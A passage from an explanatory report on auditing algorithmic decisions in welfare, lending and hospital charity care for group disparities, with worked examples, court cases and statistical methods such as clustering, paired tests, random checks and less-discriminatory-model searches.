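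Those random checks undermined the case for the score. They showed that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them, according to a letter from the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW, 2024). Distance had some predictive value, but only in certain ranges and only for students at professional colleges and universities. The letter also says that the new figures seemed to show a stronger bias than PwC's neighbourhood data, although the two methods are not directly comparable.

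In October 2024 a court ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a visit that resulted from discriminatory selection. The next month, the government decided to reverse the fines and repayment demands of about 10,000 students, including some who had cheated. It put the cost at €61 million, including €14 million for administration. In Ministerie van OCW (2026), the ministry also accepted liability for further harm. It plans to offer €500 to people who were visited but not penalised and €2,000 plus interest to those who were penalised, which it expects to cost another €80 million. It hopes to finish in 2030.

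Linkage gives an auditor actual group totals, so there is no proxy error to correct. But it requires the agency's cooperation, a legal basis for using the data, and an office that holds the attribute. Statistics Netherlands does not identify the grandchildren of migrants, so the audit counted them as students of Dutch descent. An office with disability benefit records could help audit for disability, but only for people who receive those benefits.

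### Clustering without group data

Holstege and colleagues tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on origin. Their method, hierarchical bias-aware clustering, looks for groups of similar people who get unusually bad results. The auditor chooses an outcome, in this case a high-risk score, and sets aside 20 percent of the students for testing. The rest of the data goes through these steps:

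1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster where the outcome varies most. With a yes-or-no outcome, this is the cluster whose high-risk rate is closest to 50 percent.
3. Split it in two using k-modes, a procedure that groups people who have the same categories, such as "university" and "aged 19–20".
4. Keep the split if both new clusters are large enough. Otherwise, leave the cluster whole and don't choose it again.
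5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no cluster can be split further.

The auditor then puts each student from the test set into the cluster whose typical member is most similar. A chi-squared test compares the high-risk rate in each cluster with the rate among everyone else, to see whether chance could explain the difference. The test set is kept separate from the data used to find the clusters because a search through enough groups will find some with high rates by chance. Running several tests creates a similar problem, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With three clusters, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.017.

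In the 2014 data, the method found three clusters among the 214,599 students whose distance from their parents was known:

| Typical students | Number | High-risk score | Non-European background (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At university, far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| At professional colleges | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| In vocational education, near parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The differences persisted in the test set, where 49 percent of the vocational cluster had high-risk scores, compared with 14 percent of everyone else. The 2019 data showed a similar pattern with two clusters.

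This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clustering used the same three variables as the score. Any score that depends on education, age and distance will produce clusters with different rates, even if every cluster has the same ethnic mix. The significance test confirms that the score was harder on vocational students who lived near their parents, but the points table already showed that. The researchers added the figures for migration background, which came from Statistics Netherlands, only after the clustering was finished.

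A cluster is also a poor substitute for the group. Fewer than half of the students in the vocational cluster had a non-European background, and the cluster contained only about 35 percent of all students with that background. The results would not have shown the larger gap that arose when employees chose whom to visit.

Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human experts, which is the right use for it. It would help more with a model that has hundreds of inputs, where nobody can see from the formula who does badly. If such a model often flagged people with irregular hospital stays, for example, an auditor would have a reason to survey that cluster about disability.

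### Surveys and late answers

For disability and language, asking people is often the only option. As with race, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. LinkedIn considered a statistical correction for this in its survey but judged the results would be too unreliable to guide decisions.

Answers about race can also arrive too late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied 5.3 million adult patients at more than 1,000 US primary care practices, which sent their records to a national registry that kept the date of every update. All these patients eventually had a race on file, but it arrived late for over 73 percent of them, and for more than half the delay was at least 60 days. Slow data transfer probably caused some of the delays, since patients at practices that sent updates themselves were less likely to have a delay.

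The researchers then reconstructed what an auditor would have seen at the end of the first quarter of 2018, when 59 percent of that quarter's patients had a race on file. They compared these early figures with the quarter's results once the data were complete. Patients with late records tended to be older and less healthy, so the early figures were usually too low. For instance, the early figures understated the share of Hispanic patients who had a common diabetes blood test by 5.6 percentage points.

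Comparisons between groups were more accurate than the groups' individual rates, because errors in the same direction partly cancel out. For that blood test, the average error was 4.8 points in a group's rate but 1.3 points in the gap between two groups. Local results were less reliable. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, while the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points. Across individual practices, 13 percent of the estimates were off by more than 10 points. Filling in the missing answers with BIFSG did not solve the problem and often overstated the rates for minority groups.

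Waiting fixed nearly all of this, since almost every record was complete after three years. Waiting may not work as well for aid. Sick patients return to their doctor, so a practice has more chances to ask them. The people who return to a benefits office are mostly those whose claims it approved. Someone it refused may never return, and their answers would then stay missing however long the auditor waited. The study could not measure this kind of loss, because it left out the roughly 900,000 patients who had no usable record of race. Asking everyone when they apply would avoid this problem too.

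### Computing on encrypted data

Sometimes one organisation knows people's race and another knows what happened to them, but neither wants to hand over its file. LinkedIn has this problem internally. One team holds estimates of members' race and another holds the results of the algorithm under test. Badrinarayanan and colleagues describe how the two teams calculate group averages together:

1. Each team encrypts its member numbers with its own secret key and sends them to the other team, which encrypts them again. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so the same member ends up with the same code in both files.
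2. The race team matches the two files by these codes. It can't tell which member a code belongs to, because it has deleted its original list and the other team has shuffled the rows.
3. The algorithm's results arrive under homomorphic encryption, which allows someone to add up encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones without decrypting them. The race team multiplies each result by the member's probability of belonging to a group, then adds up the products.
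4. The other team decrypts only the group totals.

Dividing each total by the sum of that group's probabilities gives the ordinary weighted estimate, and encryption does not correct the estimate's errors.

LinkedIn also changes about 5 percent of the self-reported answers at random, so nobody can be sure any particular answer is real. This has little effect on the data for large groups but can badly distort the data for small ones. If 100 of 10,000 people belong to a group, about 95 keep that label, while about 104 people outside the group receive it by chance. An auditor can correct for this because the rate of change is known, but the corrected estimate is less precise.

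The method would be more valuable if an agency used it with an organisation that holds real answers, such as a statistics office or a health insurer. The result would then be as good as ordinary linkage, without either side giving the other a readable list. Small groups would still need protection, because someone could run a test twice, omitting one person the second time, and work out that person's data from the difference. LinkedIn requires a minimum number of records and prior approval for each new test.

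### Changing only the name

A paired test needs no data about real people's race. The auditor submits the same file twice, changing only the name, and compares the decisions. Researchers have long tested employers this way with invented CVs. The test also suits language models that read whole applications, such as the AI case reader in Michigan, because a name in a document can affect the output even if nobody chose it as an input.

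Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 files through a model, once with a name common among white applicants and once with a name common among Black applicants:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Approved with both names | 700 |
| Refused with both names | 250 |
| Approved only with the white name | 35 |
| Approved only with the Black name | 15 |

The approval rate is 2 points higher with the white names. The significance test uses only the 50 pairs with different results. If the names had no effect, these pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would happen less than 1 percent of the time. Language models can also give different answers to identical files, so the auditor should run some files twice with the same name to see how much of the variation is random. Using many names is best, because a single name may also suggest a social class or an age.

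A clear difference is strong evidence of disparate treatment, since nothing else in the file has changed. The same approach can test the effect of adding a sentence that mentions a wheelchair, or of translating the application into another language.

But a paired test misses most disparate impact. The Dutch score did not use names, so an auditor could have changed the name on every student's file without changing any scores. The test would have shown no difference, even though students with a non-European background were twice as likely to have a high-risk score that year. A clean paired test rules out only one way of discriminating, so a vendor cannot use it to prove that a system is fair.

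### When the agency withholds its data

All of these methods are easier with the agency's help, which outsiders often don't get. The journalists who exposed the Dutch grant checks collected cases from lawyers instead. Dutch News' *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation* reports that the broadcaster NOS and the news website Investico spoke to 32 lawyers, who had handled 376 cases, and concluded that DUO accused students with ethnic minority roots "noticeably more often".

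Such a sample can't measure a disparity precisely, because students who hire lawyers may differ from other accused students, and the auditor also needs to know who received the grant. If the 376 cases had reflected the backgrounds of all grant holders in 2014, about 83 would have involved students with a non-European background. But most students in higher education lost this grant after 2015, and the same calculation for vocational students in 2019 gives about 179. The journalists were still right about the direction of the disparity. Official figures later showed that students with a non-European background made up 79 to 85 percent of those who formally objected to DUO's decisions in the four years examined. The investigation also ended the use of the score and led to the audits that measured the gap properly.

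Outsiders can also rebuild a model. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the French group La Quadrature du Net did this for the family benefits agency's fraud score, using invented claimants. This method can show what kinds of people would get a high score, but not how many real claimants are affected.

If an agency is willing to release some data, a good table of results by group is often more useful than a small file of individual records. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other public health coverage. In the reoffending case, when the true racial gap was 7 points, more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people showed a gap in the wrong direction. With samples of 500, a quarter did. Removing one important variable before running the model could also mislead the auditor. Group totals from more than 5,000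 people stayed accurate even after the researchers added enough random noise to give strong privacy protection. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only totals of this kind, broken down by gender, to examine a fraud model for childcare benefits, and those totals later served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

However, the totals must be detailed enough to reveal disparities. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79 percent of the men's rate. A single table by gender would have hidden this gap. The software vendor kept its matching method secret from the agency and the auditor, so the auditor could not tell how much the software contributed to the gap. Gender was also missing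 from 24 percent of the records.

Some agencies release nothing. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that matches welfare records in the Indian state of Telangana, but was refused access and published its method instead. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of working systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in ten years, although Latin America alone has 234 known public-sector algorithms. Even a completed audit may stay secret, as did one of a child-welfare model that scores 3.9 million children.

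The table sets out what an auditor needs for each method and what the results can support:

| Method | Data needed | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Linkage through a statistics office | The agency's records and an official register that holds the attribute | The size of the disparity at each stage, for groups in the register |
| Clustering | The agency's records, without the attribute | Which kinds of people do badly, as a lead for further work |
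| Survey or self-report | Answers from a representative sample, with dates | The size of the disparity, within a margin of error, if non-response is not distorting it |
| Encrypted computation | One party with the attribute or an estimate of it, another with the outcomes | The same as an unencrypted comparison of the same data |
| Paired test | Permission to run test files through the system | Whether the changed detail affects the decision |
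| Rebuilt model | The formula or detailed documentation | Which kinds of people would score high, if the copy is accurate |
| Cases from lawyers or claimants | Enough cases and a suitable comparison group | Grounds for demanding the agency's data |

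## What should groups be compared on when the decision concerns need or debt?

An auditor who knows or can estimate which group each person belongs to can easily measure a gap between groups. Judging whether the gap is fair also requires knowing the right decision for each person. Lenders eventually learn this for the loans they make, because a borrower either repays or doesn't, but a benefits office that pays a claim learns nothing more about whether the person needed the money.

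### What repayment can show

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited a large US online lending platform that automates all its approval and pricing decisions. They had the repayment histories of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 and every variable the platform's risk model used. The platform had estimated borrowers' race with BISG and their gender from their first names.

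The researchers compared how profitable loans to each group were, a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should be about equally profitable. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has charged that group too much for its risk. The researchers did not rely on adverse impact ratios, since a group may pay higher interest only because it poses a higher credit risk. Creditworthiness is the only business reason US courts have accepted for a disparity in lending.

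They measured profit as an annual rate of return, so a $1,000 loan that brings in $1,080 after a year returns 8 percent:

| Borrowers | Annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men therefore got better terms than others, and women got worse ones.

Comparing default rates would have been simpler but could have been misleading. Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose risk of default is below 10 percent and judges that risk perfectly. If accepted borrowers in group A have risks of 2 to 4 percent and those in group B have risks of 6 to 8 percent, group B will default more often, even though the lender applied the same standard to both. Economists call this inframarginality. Comparing profits largely avoids this problem because interest rates rise with risk.

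Coots and colleagues then looked for other explanations of the profit gaps. The platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans, but its target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so their loans should have earned more, not less. Differences in how much groups shop around didn't explain the gaps either, since the gaps remained in a simulation where everyone accepted the first offer.

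The most likely cause was the risk model. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same variables, without race or gender. Their model underestimated Black borrowers' chance of default and overestimated women's. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, but a lender that did this would be committing disparate treatment. The change would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised it for women by 1.5.

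The test covers pricing but can't show whether approvals were fair, because repayment is visible only for loans that the platform made. If a lender turned away Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly, profits would still be equal across groups.

### Comparing people with the same entitlement

Aid has no return to compare, so the auditor has to look at whether people with the same entitlement get the same treatment:

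| Decision | People to compare | Burden to count |
|---|---|---|
| Granting aid | People who qualify under the rules | Refusal, or no offer of aid |
| Setting a payment | People with the same true income | A charge above what that income justifies |
| Choosing whom to check | People whose claims are correct | A check, a delay or a lost payment |

Agencies that check claims often defend themselves by citing the share of checks that find something wrong. Inframarginality affects this figure too. If an agency checks everyone with at least a 20 percent risk of a false claim, its checks will find false claims more often in the group that has more people far above that threshold. Unlike a loan, a home visit has no interest rate that could adjust for the difference. For this reason too, the higher success rate of the Dutch home visits to students with a non-European background did not show that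 officials had applied one standard to everyone.

The auditor also has to decide which errors count. As the tax audits showed, looking for overclaimed credits leads to very different people than looking for unpaid tax.

### Selective labels and random checks

An agency learns the right answer only for the cases it chose to approve or investigate, and this selective labels problem can make a biased programme look fair.

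Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups apply for aid. The programme approves 6,000 from group A and 5,000 from group B. Later checks find that 5 percent of the people it approved in each group did not qualify. The programme looks equally accurate for both groups, and the agency can argue that fewer people in group B qualified.

Now suppose the agency picks 200 refused applicants from each group at random and examines their cases in full. It finds that 20 of those from group A and 60 of those from group B did qualify:

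| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and qualified | 5,700 | 4,750 |
| Refused | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Refused but qualified (estimate from sample) | 400 | 1,500 |
| All who qualified | 6,100 | 6,250 |
| **Share of qualified applicants refused** | **6.6%** | **24%** |

The agency's argument was wrong, because slightly more people in group B qualified. Allowing for sampling error, the refusal rate for qualified applicants is roughly 4 to 9 percent in group A and 20 to 28 percent in group B.

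The sample of refused applicants has to be random because those who appeal, or whose cases look odd to an employee, may differ from the rest. For fraud models, the random sample should come from claims the model did not flag. Sampling refused applicants also helps when comparing alternative models, since another model might approve people the current one refuses.

Random checks should be easier for aid than for lending. A lender would have to give loans to people it expects to default and wait years to see whether they repay. Eligibility for aid is already a fact, and an official can often establish it from payslips and a tenancy agreement. The checks still take staff time and burden people who have done nothing wrong, so an agency should keep paying claimants while it checks them. It should also treat unanswered letters as missing data, not as proof of a false claim.

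### The missing denominator

Sampling refused applicants still leaves out people who qualify but never apply. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows how many there can be. It pays adults with little or no income R370 a month, or about US$23. In April 2022, the government lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 a month and made the internet the only way to apply. The judgment by Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, gives the numbers before and after:

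| | March 2022 | April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 15.8 million | 8.1 million |
| Approvals | 10.9 million | 5.6 million |
| Share of applications approved | 69% | 69% |

An auditor who had only the application records would have seen the same approval rate in both months, although the government approved 5.3 million fewer people. Some of those people no longer qualified under the lower limit. But the government raised the limit to R624 later that year after a legal challenge, and it estimated that about 18.3 million people had incomes below that. In March 2023, the government approved 8.3 million of 14 million applicants, which is 59 percent of applicants but at most 45 percent of the people estimated to qualify.

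Comparing approval rates among applicants can hide a gap between groups in the share of eligible people who receive aid. Suppose 1,000 people in each group qualify, and 800 of them apply in group A and 500 in group B. If the programme approves 90 percent of the applicants from each group, the approval rates are equal, but aid reaches 72 percent of those who qualify in group A and only 45 percent in group B.

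The right denominator depends on what the auditor is testing. For a scoring rule, it is everyone the rule scored. For the whole process, including an online form that some people can't use, it is everyone who qualifies. An agency can't count everyone who qualifies from its own files, so the auditor needs a household survey that records both income and the protected attribute.

### A court rejects automated vetting

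South Africa also automated the vetting of people who did apply. The social security agency looked them up in government databases covering tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and the population register, and asked their banks how much money had come into their accounts that month. Anyone who had received more than R624 was ineligible, whatever the money was for. A woman who earned R400 and held R300 for a neighbour would have been over the limit. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) notes that a temporary loan could count as income in the same way.

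The databases also contained errors, because people stayed on them after their circumstances had changed. The organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 estimate that the unemployment data were one to two years out of date. According to that estimate, the system wrongly rejected about 4.5 million of the 13 million people who qualified.

In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria declared the rules behind both checks unconstitutional and defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments. The Treasury had argued that no other method could prove income as reliably in such a large programme, and that appeals would catch mistakes. The court accepted that the risk of abuse was large but rejected a safeguard that also excluded people who qualified. Appeals were a weak remedy because applicants could not submit new evidence, a rule the government conceded was too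 narrow. For the same reason, an auditor could not use the appeal decisions to find out who had qualified.

The case concerned the constitutional rights to social security and equality. The court could compare the number of people who qualified with the number the government planned to pay, and did not need to measure a racial gap.

The government has appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills. The government warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons (2026) in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. About 8 million people now receive the grant.

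### Hospital bills: who qualifies and who will pay

Hospital bills involve both need and debt. Non-profit hospitals in the United States must have a policy on free or discounted care, and most base eligibility on income and household size. But many patients never apply, because the process overwhelms them or they avoid reading their bills, according to HFMA's *More hospitals adopt tech-driven screenings for charity care eligibility* (2025). Presumptive eligibility, in which the hospital uses existing data to decide who qualifies without an application, can reach these patients.

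The software typically uses credit and neighbourhood data to estimate a patient's income relative to household size. The hospital then takes this estimate as a percentage of the federal poverty level and compares it with the limit in its policy. Grady Health in Georgia does this when patients register and automatically gives a discount to anyone the software places between 0 and 400 percent.

Errors in household size can matter as much as errors in income. A patient whose family of four has an income of $60,000 a year is at about 187 percent of the 2025 poverty level. If the software incorrectly lists the patient as living alone on that income, the figure becomes about 383 percent. Many hospitals set their income limit for financial assistance at 200 or 300 percent, so they would bill this patient.

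Other software predicts how likely a patient is to pay. Undue Medical Debt's *Improving FAP Presumptive Eligibility in the Age of Un(der)insurance*, a guide from a non-profit that clears patients' debts, warns hospitals against confusing this prediction with an estimate of whether the patient can afford the bill. Both kinds of score use payment histories and credit data, but a patient's likelihood of paying doesn't always match their ability to pay.

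*Can AI help reduce medical debt?*, the Lown Institute's summary of an article by Christopher Goodman and Kelsey Chalmers, gives an example of how this happens. A single mother who earns $35,000 a year has a short hospital stay. Most non-profit hospitals would treat her for free under their own policies, and a tool that estimates eligibility would identify her as eligible. A tool that predicts payment might rate her as very likely to pay because she has a good credit score and has paid past hospital bills. The hospital might then pursue her for payment. She could pay by going without other things, and Undue Medical Debt warns that patients like her may put off further care.

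Trinity Health's billing partner has seen the same conflict from the hospital's side. As the hospital chain moved screening earlier in the billing process, charity care rose and bad debt fell. But the manager told HFMA that some patients who now get charity care would have paid eventually. A lender would count that as lost income, although under the hospital's own policy charity care is the right result for every such patient who qualifies.

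For the same reason, a payment score could pass a lender's accuracy test and still be unfair. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups qualify for free care, and a score predicts perfectly that 30 in group A and 50 in group B would pay if billed. A hospital that bills everyone predicted to pay would wrongly bill 30 percent of the qualifying patients in group A and 50 percent of those in group B.

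Supporters of payment scores told Undue Medical Debt that the scores help exclude higher-income patients who would otherwise get charity care by mistake. Such mistakes are a real problem, and Trinity's billing partner also thinks its screening is probably a little too generous. But asking patients to confirm their income and household size would address the problem without penalising poor people for paying their bills.

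### Thin credit files and missing audits

The software has less data on a patient with a thin credit file, meaning little or no history of borrowing, and may return no income estimate. The hospital could then ask about the patient's income or send a bill. If the software returned nothing for 5 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, and the hospital billed all of those patients, it would create a disparity even if every score were correct. An auditor should therefore count "no result" as an outcome and not drop those patients from the test.

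Undue Medical Debt recommends routine spot-checks that compare awards with information from patients. These checks would find people who got charity care by mistake, but not people the software missed. A bias audit would also need a random sample of patients whom the software turned down or returned no result for. The manager at Trinity's billing partner said that patients who call about a bill and score near the limit often turn out to qualify. Checking only patients who call would miss eligible people who don't.

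Neither Undue Medical Debt's guide nor AcademyHealth's research brief *Hospitals and Medical Debt* (2026) mentions a published bias audit of these scores, though one may exist elsewhere. Neither gives hospitals evidence that the scores work equally well for different racial groups. The AcademyHealth brief recommends tools that check whether patients meet a hospital's eligibility criteria instead of predicting whether they will pay.

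The American Hospital Association encourages its members to consider some form of presumptive eligibility and describes the programmes as increasingly accurate and easy to set up. HFMA reports that hospital executives are less sure about accuracy, and that some have tested the tools late in the billing process before using them earlier. Goodman and Chalmers worry that outside vendors make decisions harder to question, since hospital staff can no longer explain why a patient was refused. They also point out that some hospitals run the software only after billing the patient.

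### California's screening duty

California will require hospitals to screen patients from 1 July 2027. CalMatters (2025) reported that negotiations had delayed the requirement by two years to give hospitals time to buy the software, but that the California Hospital Association still opposed the bill in July 2025.

Under the final text, in Counsel Stack's *§ 127406* (2025), hospitals must presume that patients qualify if they are homeless, if the hospital approved them in the previous six months and nothing has changed, or if someone in their family is enrolled in a programme such as food aid. Hospitals must also screen people who are uninsured, have certain kinds of Medi-Cal coverage (the state's public insurance for people on low incomes), or bought a plan through the state's insurance marketplace. A low-paid worker with employer insurance may meet none of these conditions, and would then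 have to apply.

The law addresses several of the problems with the scores. Hospitals may use outside software, but not a score that predicts payment, and they must publish the names of the products they use. If the software returns nothing or lists the patient's income as unknown, the hospital must make a good-faith effort to assess the patient from other information. This should help people with thin credit files.

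The section also requires hospitals to use the software in a way "reasonably calculated to lead to an accurate result", but it does not require them to compare accuracy between racial groups. The Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Model Documents for Hospital Financial Assistance* lists a similar ban on payment scores under the heading "Bias-Free Systems". That heading overstates the ban's effect, because an income estimate that relies on ZIP codes and credit histories can also be biased.

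### Records that cover some people better than others

Thin files are visible if the software reports that it found nothing, but missing records in government data can look like a real value. US agencies often have medical claims for people on public insurance but not for the privately insured. If a person's count of mental health treatments is zero, they may have had none, or they may have had treatments that a private insurer paid for.

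Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, studied what this does to risk scores. A simplified case shows the mechanism. Take 100 publicly insured and 100 privately insured people. Half of each group had no treatments and have a true risk of 0, and the other half had two treatments and have a true risk of 20. The agency's records show zero treatments for everyone with private insurance:

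| | Recorded treatments | True risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, none (50 people) | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Public, two (50) | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Private, none (50) | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Private, two (50) | 0 | 20 | 6.7 |

Among the 150 people with a recorded zero, 50 have a risk of 20, so the model predicts the average, 6.7, for all 150. If the agency investigates everyone with a score above 10, it will investigate half of the publicly insured people and none of the privately insured, although the two groups are equally risky. The model also underestimates the link between treatment and risk, adding 6.7 points to the score for each recorded treatment instead of 10.

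When a model uses several variables and one is unreliable, it partly compensates by giving more weight to variables correlated with that one. In theory, this can lead it to select the group with less reliable records more often. But when Akpinar and colleagues replaced values with zeros for one group in census income data and in criminal records, the model usually selected that group less often, and the drop grew as more values were replaced.

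Simple repairs did not work reliably. Removing hours worked from the income data, for example, made the model select too many women as high earners, because it could no longer account for women working fewer hours on average. Even a model that had learned the true relationship made biased predictions from incomplete records. New methods that estimate how often records are incomplete had some success in reducing the gaps.

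Being on record can help people when an algorithm is used to identify need, although it hurts them when the purpose is to detect fraud. A hospital that accepts enrolment in food aid as proof of low income will quickly identify patients who receive public benefits. Equally poor patients who don't claim any will depend on the credit-based estimate. An auditor should find out what a zero means in each field, then compare error rates for people inside and outside the public programmes.

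### Rare burdens and the four-fifths rule

An auditor who compares the right people can still miss a large gap by using the wrong ratio. Suppose a fraud model flags 1 percent of the honest claimants in group A and 3 percent of those in group B. The adverse impact ratio for not being flagged is 97 ÷ 99, or 0.98. This passes the four-fifths test, although the model flags honest claimants in group B three times as often as those in group A.

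The rarer the burden, the larger the gap that can pass. If the model flags a share q of group A, the ratio stays at or above 0.80 as long as it flags no more than 0.2 + 0.8q of group B:

| Flagged in group A | Most it can flag in group B and still pass | Times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.8% | 20.8 |
| 5% | 24% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 28% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 36% | 1.8 |

An auditor should therefore divide the rates of the burden itself, which gives 3 in the first example. This ratio is unreliable in small samples. With 200 honest claimants in each group, rates of 1 and 3 percent would mean 2 people and 6, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 20,000 in each group, the same rates would mean 200 people and 600, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

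The auditor also needs to report what happens to people who are flagged. A threefold gap between groups does far more harm when a flag freezes a family's tax refund than when it delays an advance by a day.

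## Can a less discriminatory alternative be found, and does the search work for aid?

In the third step of the US disparate impact test, the challenger must prove that a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) exists. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), it must also be one the defendant "could find without undue hardship". The usual methods of finding an LDA require the trained model or much of its training data, so the institution is better placed to search than the challenger.

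### Why equally accurate models can differ

Many models can predict equally well while burdening groups differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 past applicants. Both models are right about the 800 whose data clearly indicate repayment or default. The other 200 are close calls, and each model gets a different 100 of them wrong. If one model wrongly refuses mainly people in group B and the other spreads its wrong refusals evenly, the first has a larger disparity between groups, even though both are 90 percent accurate.

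Chance details of training, such as which records a model learns from and in what order, can determine which close cases it gets wrong. To measure this effect, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about 4 million models on public data about incomes, employment and mortgages. The gap between white and other people's selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models of the same type, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points.

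These models were trained on samples of only 3,000 people. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more, and the researchers expect retraining to make less difference with that much data. A benefits office with a few thousand past investigations is closer to the experiment's conditions.

### Four ways to search

Here are three invented models that a lender has tested on 1,000 people from each group. In group A, 600 would repay, and in group B, 500 would:

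| | Current model | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 620 | 610 | 600 |
| Approved in group B | 430 | 500 | 550 |
| **Adverse impact ratio** | **0.69** | **0.82** | **0.92** |
| Approved but would default | 155 | 185 | 225 |
| Refused but would repay | 205 | 175 | 175 |
| **Accuracy** | **82%** | **82%** | **80%** |

The simplest search drops one variable at a time. The analyst retrains the model without, say, the ZIP code, records the new accuracy and adverse impact ratio, then puts the variable back and tries the next one. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan gives the example of a bank that uses changes of surname and the number of joint bank accounts to predict default. Both variables predict default only because they reveal who is divorced. If a record of military service predicted default just as well and was unrelated to marital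 status, the bank should use that instead. Fagan's general rule is to remove a proxy whenever removing it does not reduce accuracy.

Dropping variables one at a time can miss many alternatives that discriminate less, because the remaining variables may together carry the same information. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. A model with 43 inputs, like Kenya's means test, has about 8.8 trillion combinations.

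The second method is to train many candidate models and choose among them. The analyst first decides how much accuracy the lender can give up, then trains models with different random starting points, settings and variables. The analyst discards every model that loses more accuracy than allowed and chooses the remaining one with the smallest gap. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the lender in the example would choose model 2, and with 2 points it would choose model 3. Black and colleagues learned in interviews that some lenders train thousands of candidates with a tolerance of 1 to 2 percent. The analyst should then measure the chosen model's gap again on new data, because the smallest of many measured gaps is partly due to luck.

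*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing different types of model first, such as logistic regression and random forests. This takes less work than fine-tuning thousands of versions of one type, so it suits organisations with few data scientists.

A third method builds the gap into training. Instead of minimising errors alone, the computer minimises:

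error rate + λ × gap in approval rates

The number λ sets how much the disparity counts relative to error. The gaps in the example are 19, 11 and 5 points, so model 2 scores 18 + 11λ and model 3 scores 20 + 5λ. Model 2 has the lowest score if λ is below one-third, and model 3 does if it is above. Choosing λ = 1/3 means accepting one more point of error for every three points off the gap. Hays and colleagues also tried Fairlearn, a software package that trains models under a limit on the gap. It produced smaller gaps overall, but they still varied a lot from one training run to the next, so training several models was still worthwhile.

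Exact optimisation looks for the least discriminatory model of a given type. For a simple scorecard, a computer can search the permitted points for each answer, ruling out whole ranges of values at once. If the search finishes without finding a better scorecard, none exists for that data and those permitted values. Hays and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gillis, Meursault and Ustun as showing that this is possible for some simpler models. It is usually infeasible for complex models such as neural networks.

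### When has the search gone far enough?

Critics object that a search that works by retraining models could go on forever, since the next model might always be fairer. Pace, a consultant who writes about fair lending, complained in 2022 that nobody had proposed a limit on the time and money lenders should spend on the search. Hays and colleagues respond with a stopping rule.

The lender first sets a threshold γ, equal to the cost of training one more model divided by the value of reducing the gap by one point. If a model costs $100 to train and the lender values each point of reduction at $1,000, γ is 0.1 points. The lender should keep training models as long as it expects the next one to reduce the gap by more than γ.

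The expected reduction is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The lender knows neither number, but it can put a ceiling on both. The improvement can't be larger than the best gap so far, u, because a gap can't shrink below zero. After t models, the ceiling on the chance of a better one is:

p(t) = 1 − ((t − 1) ÷ α + 1)^(−1 ÷ (t − 1))

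Here α is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, such as 0.05. The lender stops when u × p(t) falls below γ. After 100 models, p(t) is 7.4 percent, so if the best gap so far is 10 points, one more model is expected to reduce it by at most 0.74 points. After 1,000 models, that limit is just under 0.1 points and the lender can stop.

This ceiling holds at every step at once, so it can be checked after every model. With an ordinary confidence limit, someone who checks that often and stops at a convenient moment will sometimes stop on a fluke. The ceiling is also cautious. In the experiments, the true expected gain had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, but the rule typically required tens of models more than necessary, and sometimes many more. The extra models cost little when training is cheap, and the researchers put their own cost at about $0.00004 per model.

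The lender still has to decide how much it values reducing disparity, but the rule lets a court infer that value. If the court can see when the lender stopped searching, it can work out how little the lender must have valued a smaller gap.

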